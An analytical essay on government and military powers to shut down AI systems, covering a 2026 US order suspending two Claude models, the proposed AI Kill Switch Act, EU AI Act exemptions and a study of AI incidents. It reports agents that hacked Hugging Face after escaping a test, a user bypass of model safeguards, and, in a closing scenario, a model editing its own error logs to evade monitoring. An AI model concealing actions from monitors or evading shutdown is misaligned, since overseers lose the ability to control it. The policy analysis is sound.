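This arrangement suits attack drones better than air defence. Wrongly calling off a drone usually loses one target, which another drone can attack later, but wrongly switching off a Patriot battery during a raid exposes everyone it protects. In air defence, an operator's stop order should therefore hold fire on one track while the battery keeps engaging the others. Switching off the whole battery should require a second person's agreement unless it is plainly firing at friendly aircraft.

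## Shutdown laws and their military exemptions

Governments have begun to claim legal power to stop private AI systems. The European Union's AI Act excludes purely military systems from its rules. The main American bill has no such exclusion, but its definitions leave out models that an army builds and runs for itself. Armed forces have their own rules for stopping AI systems, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but those rules keep the decision within the chain of command.

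### The June 2026 export-control order

The US government stopped two commercial models in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, through a programme that involved the government.

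On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government cited national security and a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards. It disclosed no specific finding and has not published the order or its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

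The cyber-defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Neither the government nor Anthropic had intended to cut off American defenders, so for them this was a false stop. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 around 26 June, so some defenders went without the model for about two weeks, and others may have waited longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass and the government validated it. Perez doesn't estimate how much losing Mythos 5 harmed the defenders. If Anthropic was right that other models were about as good, the defenders could have switched to those, but then the order would also have done little to hinder attackers.

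The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not cover the Pentagon's Claude Gov. Anthropic could not have switched off Claude Gov even if the order had covered it.

Perez treats the questions to ask about any stop as four dimensions, and the June order raised all of them:

- Technical affordances are what someone can interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects. Anthropic could cut access, but not for foreign nationals alone.
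- Interruption authority is who may stop what, and over whose objection. Export law gave the government a lever over foreign access, but no statute said who could halt a model.
- Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. The government thought a demonstrated bypass was enough, and Anthropic did not.
- Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts when people start, check or contest a stop. Anthropic knew the model best but had a financial interest in keeping it running, while the government kept its own evidence to itself.

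A stop can fail on any one of these. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado, for example, lacked good evidence.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, and the bill would give the government a clear process instead.

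The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft that Lieu's office published, applies to companies that operate an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one. The company must also offer that technology to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

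The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend specific accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

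The secretary could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
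- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second event requires any harm. The fourth, pursuing an unintended goal, is so broad that it arguably covers an agent that deletes a colleague's files while tidying a shared folder. The order must be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in that case, but the secretary decides what is proportionate. However, as Perez notes, the power applies only once an incident has happened, so the secretary couldn't use it against an imminent danger.

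A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. After notice and a chance to be heard, it could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request is considered denied if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for orders and no conditions for resuming service.

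Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the June episode and OpenAI's July incident, when the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, but the text fits neither well. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in such a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. A government lawyer could argue that the test no longer counted as one once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But a model with no customers also might not meet the revenue test. In June, the government complained that users could get round the safeguards. The secretary would have had no grounds for an order unless that had already led to one of the four events.

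On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, a Republican like Moran, also endorsed a kill-switch requirement in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A rival proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The secretary could therefore act before any harm occurs and before a model is on sale.

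### What the bill would mean for the Pentagon

The Kill Switch Act has no exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies. However, it doesn't cover a model that the Pentagon trains and runs itself, because the Pentagon doesn't meet the Act's threshold of $500 million a year in revenue from selling access to the model.

The bill's requirements for suppliers are less clear. A company must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If that includes a copy on a closed military network, the bill would force Anthropic to build the remote switch that the Pentagon accused it of having. If it includes only what the company operates, the requirement would not cover the military copy. The second reading is more plausible, because Congress would be unlikely to give suppliers a switch inside classified networks without saying so. The secretary could settle this by rule, because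 the bill requires the secretary to consider how companies deploy their technology and make its weights available.

By contrast, if a model that OpenAI supplies to the Pentagon through the cloud caused a covered incident, the Homeland Security secretary could order OpenAI to shut it down for every customer. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the head of the Pentagon. The president could presumably settle any dispute between the departments. Still, the bill would give the Pentagon another reason to insist on its own copies, which nobody outside the department can stop.

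### The European exclusion

The AI Act gives the customer's staff the power to stop a high-risk system. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) will require suppliers to deliver them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. High-risk systems include those that decide which emergency patients to treat first. Under Article 26(5), an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

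Under the EU AI Act, a national regulator can order a supplier to withdraw or recall a system. The European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model and can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Perez finds that no authority may order the use of the Article 14 stop button, and that the Act doesn't say when a stopped system may restart.

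Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as government agencies. The Act's preamble justifies it on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

The first reason is a real limit on what the EU can regulate. The second is weak when it comes to stopping AI systems. The law of war requires people to cancel an attack that has become unlawful, but no treaty specifically requires a stop control on an autonomous weapon. The duty to cancel also has little bearing on a model that schedules aircraft maintenance or summarises intelligence.

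The word "exclusively" limits the Act's military exemption. If a company sells the same system to a hospital and an air command, the system must meet the Act's requirements, including the stop button. The air command's own use remains outside the Act, so the command may receive a button that no European rule obliges it to use. A military system also comes under the Act if someone moves it to civilian work, such as policing or disaster relief.

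Governments don't always exempt themselves from shutdown rules. In September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered safeguards for the state's own AI purchases, including consideration of a "kill switch" for certain systems. An army could write the same requirement into its contracts and give its own officers control of the switch.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Supporters of new stop powers can point to Perez's finding that nobody and nothing interrupted the system in 972 of 1,213 AI incidents, or about 80 percent. The study began with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified the other 1,400. Perez then removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

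Companies carried out 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch. The count excludes withdrawals made after the harm was complete.

The two models agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The sample also overrepresents failures, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to this catalogue, and the rate for AI systems in general could be much lower.

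Perez also examined what was missing in the 632 cases where a stop was possible in principle but absent. In 506 of them, or 80 percent, it was legal authority. This figure is weaker support for giving a minister the power to order shutdowns than it appears, because it depends heavily on one coding rule. The study counted harms from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. This rule appears in Claude's reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to 28 percent. Perez's own check reverses only the 78 cases that the rule decided when the two models disagreed, which lowers the share to 68 percent.

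The rule is reasonable for deepfakes, but deepfakes have little in common with software that runs a hospital or an air defence system. Among systems that acted with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. For the systems that matter most here, the study therefore supports requiring companies to build a working shutdown mechanism more strongly than it supports letting a minister order its use.

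Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Most of these provide for stopping a service or withdrawing a licence. Only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's is the most complete, because after a serious incident developers must correct, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order them to do so. The list contains no military rules, so we can't tell from it whether armed forces are better prepared.

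### For and against a government stop power

The basic argument for a shutdown power is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. The company knows the most about a fault, but it also has the most to lose by stopping. The victims may not be its customers, as in Hugging Face's case, so they can't protect themselves by cancelling a contract. Another argument is that governments will stop models even without a statute. In June the government acted without publishing its reasons, and a statute could at least require a defined finding and a right of appeal. Even people who distrust the government should prefer this, since the alternative is a power with fewer limits.

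One objection is that officials might use such a power to punish a company they dislike. Federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit, which saw no retaliation, would also hear appeals under the Kill Switch Act. Its vague fourth category would make it easy to find a pretext. The bill would also exempt the information companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, though the secretary would have to explain each order to Congress.

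The penalties would restrain some companies much more than others. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model makes about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly risk a $20 million daily fine, even if it thought the order unlawful. A company that earns $20 billion makes about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut the model down, unless a court also ordered it to comply.

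Perez proposes limits that would address much of the worry about misuse. Each order would give its reasons, identify the activity to stop, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. Courts would review orders promptly. A determined government could still abuse the power, but it would have to keep defending the abuse in public.

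Another objection is that a mandatory switch would give attackers a single target. For hosted models the added risk is small, because the supplier can already turn off its own servers, and so can an attacker who gains control of them. Under the bill, the government would send the company an order rather than hold a switch itself. The company would need to check that the order was real, since a forged one could cut off millions of users. The objection is much stronger for copies on customers' own networks. Requiring a remote switch there would create a new channel into each network for shutdown commands, and a single theft from the supplier might give an attacker access to all of them. A local switch controlled by the customer would avoid this.

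DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the switch might not work, because the law would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate and a sufficiently sophisticated model might find a way around its switch. The bill partly addresses the reliance on companies by requiring the department to verify each shutdown, for example by inspecting the site. Making the switch independent of the model would help stop the model from getting around it, but the bill doesn't require this.

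The last objection is that stopping a model harms the services that depend on it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But it doesn't require a hospital to have a backup, and the company may not notify the hospital until after the order arrives. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients by hand. That would make stops safer whoever ordered them, including the supplier or the hospital itself.

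### One model, a hospital and an air command

Suppose a company hosts a model for two customers. A hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, and an air command uses it to rank radar tracks by threat. The company discovers that the model has been editing its own error logs so that monitoring software won't pause it. This is concealment, so the Homeland Security secretary could issue an order. The company's engineers estimate a 50 percent chance that the model's rankings are wrong too.

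Each customer should stop using the model if the chance of a fault is greater than

(harm with the backup − harm with a sound model) / (harm with a faulty model − harm with a sound model).

The figures below are invented and show units of harm per day.

| Customer | Sound model | Faulty model | Backup | Stop if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that practises sorting patients by hand | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11% |
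| Hospital that doesn't | 1 | 10 | 6 | 56% |
| Air command on a quiet day | 1 | 10 | 3 | 22% |
| Air command during a raid | 10 | 100 | 80 | 78% |

At 50 percent, the hospital that practises should stop using the model, and the one that doesn't should continue. The air command should stop on a quiet day but not during a raid. If the secretary shuts the model down for everyone during a raid, expected harm falls by 3.5 units a day at the hospital that practises and rises by 25 at the air command.

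The bill would let the secretary suspend only the hospital's account, which is the better order in this case. But the secretary might not know about the raid and wouldn't have to ask the Pentagon. A small amendment could require the secretary to consult the Pentagon first, except when waiting would be more dangerous than stopping.

In Europe, the hospital's staff could press the stop button at once, and the hospital would have to suspend the system if it had reason to think the system posed a risk. The air command would have no such duty under the Act. It could still lose the model, because a regulator might order the company to disable the system, and Article 2(3) doesn't oblige a company to keep serving military customers.

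If the air command ran its own copy on a closed network, neither government could stop it by giving the supplier an order, so the decision would belong to the commander. That is reasonable because the commander knows about the raid, but the commander also needs to know about the edited logs. The American bill would require the company to tell users that an order exists and how it might affect them, but not to describe the fault. An officer whose copy is still running might conclude that the order does not concern the air command.

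This is a good reason to separate two kinds of exemption. One is from outside shutdown orders, which is sensible for armed forces, at least during operations, because a civilian regulator who can't see the battle shouldn't be able to switch off an air defence. The other is from having a stop that works, which the same reasoning doesn't justify. A law could require the supplier to report the fault to the air command as quickly as to the hospital, and require the air command to name an officer who decides whether to keep the model running and records why. An inspector with the right clearance could review the decision after the raid.
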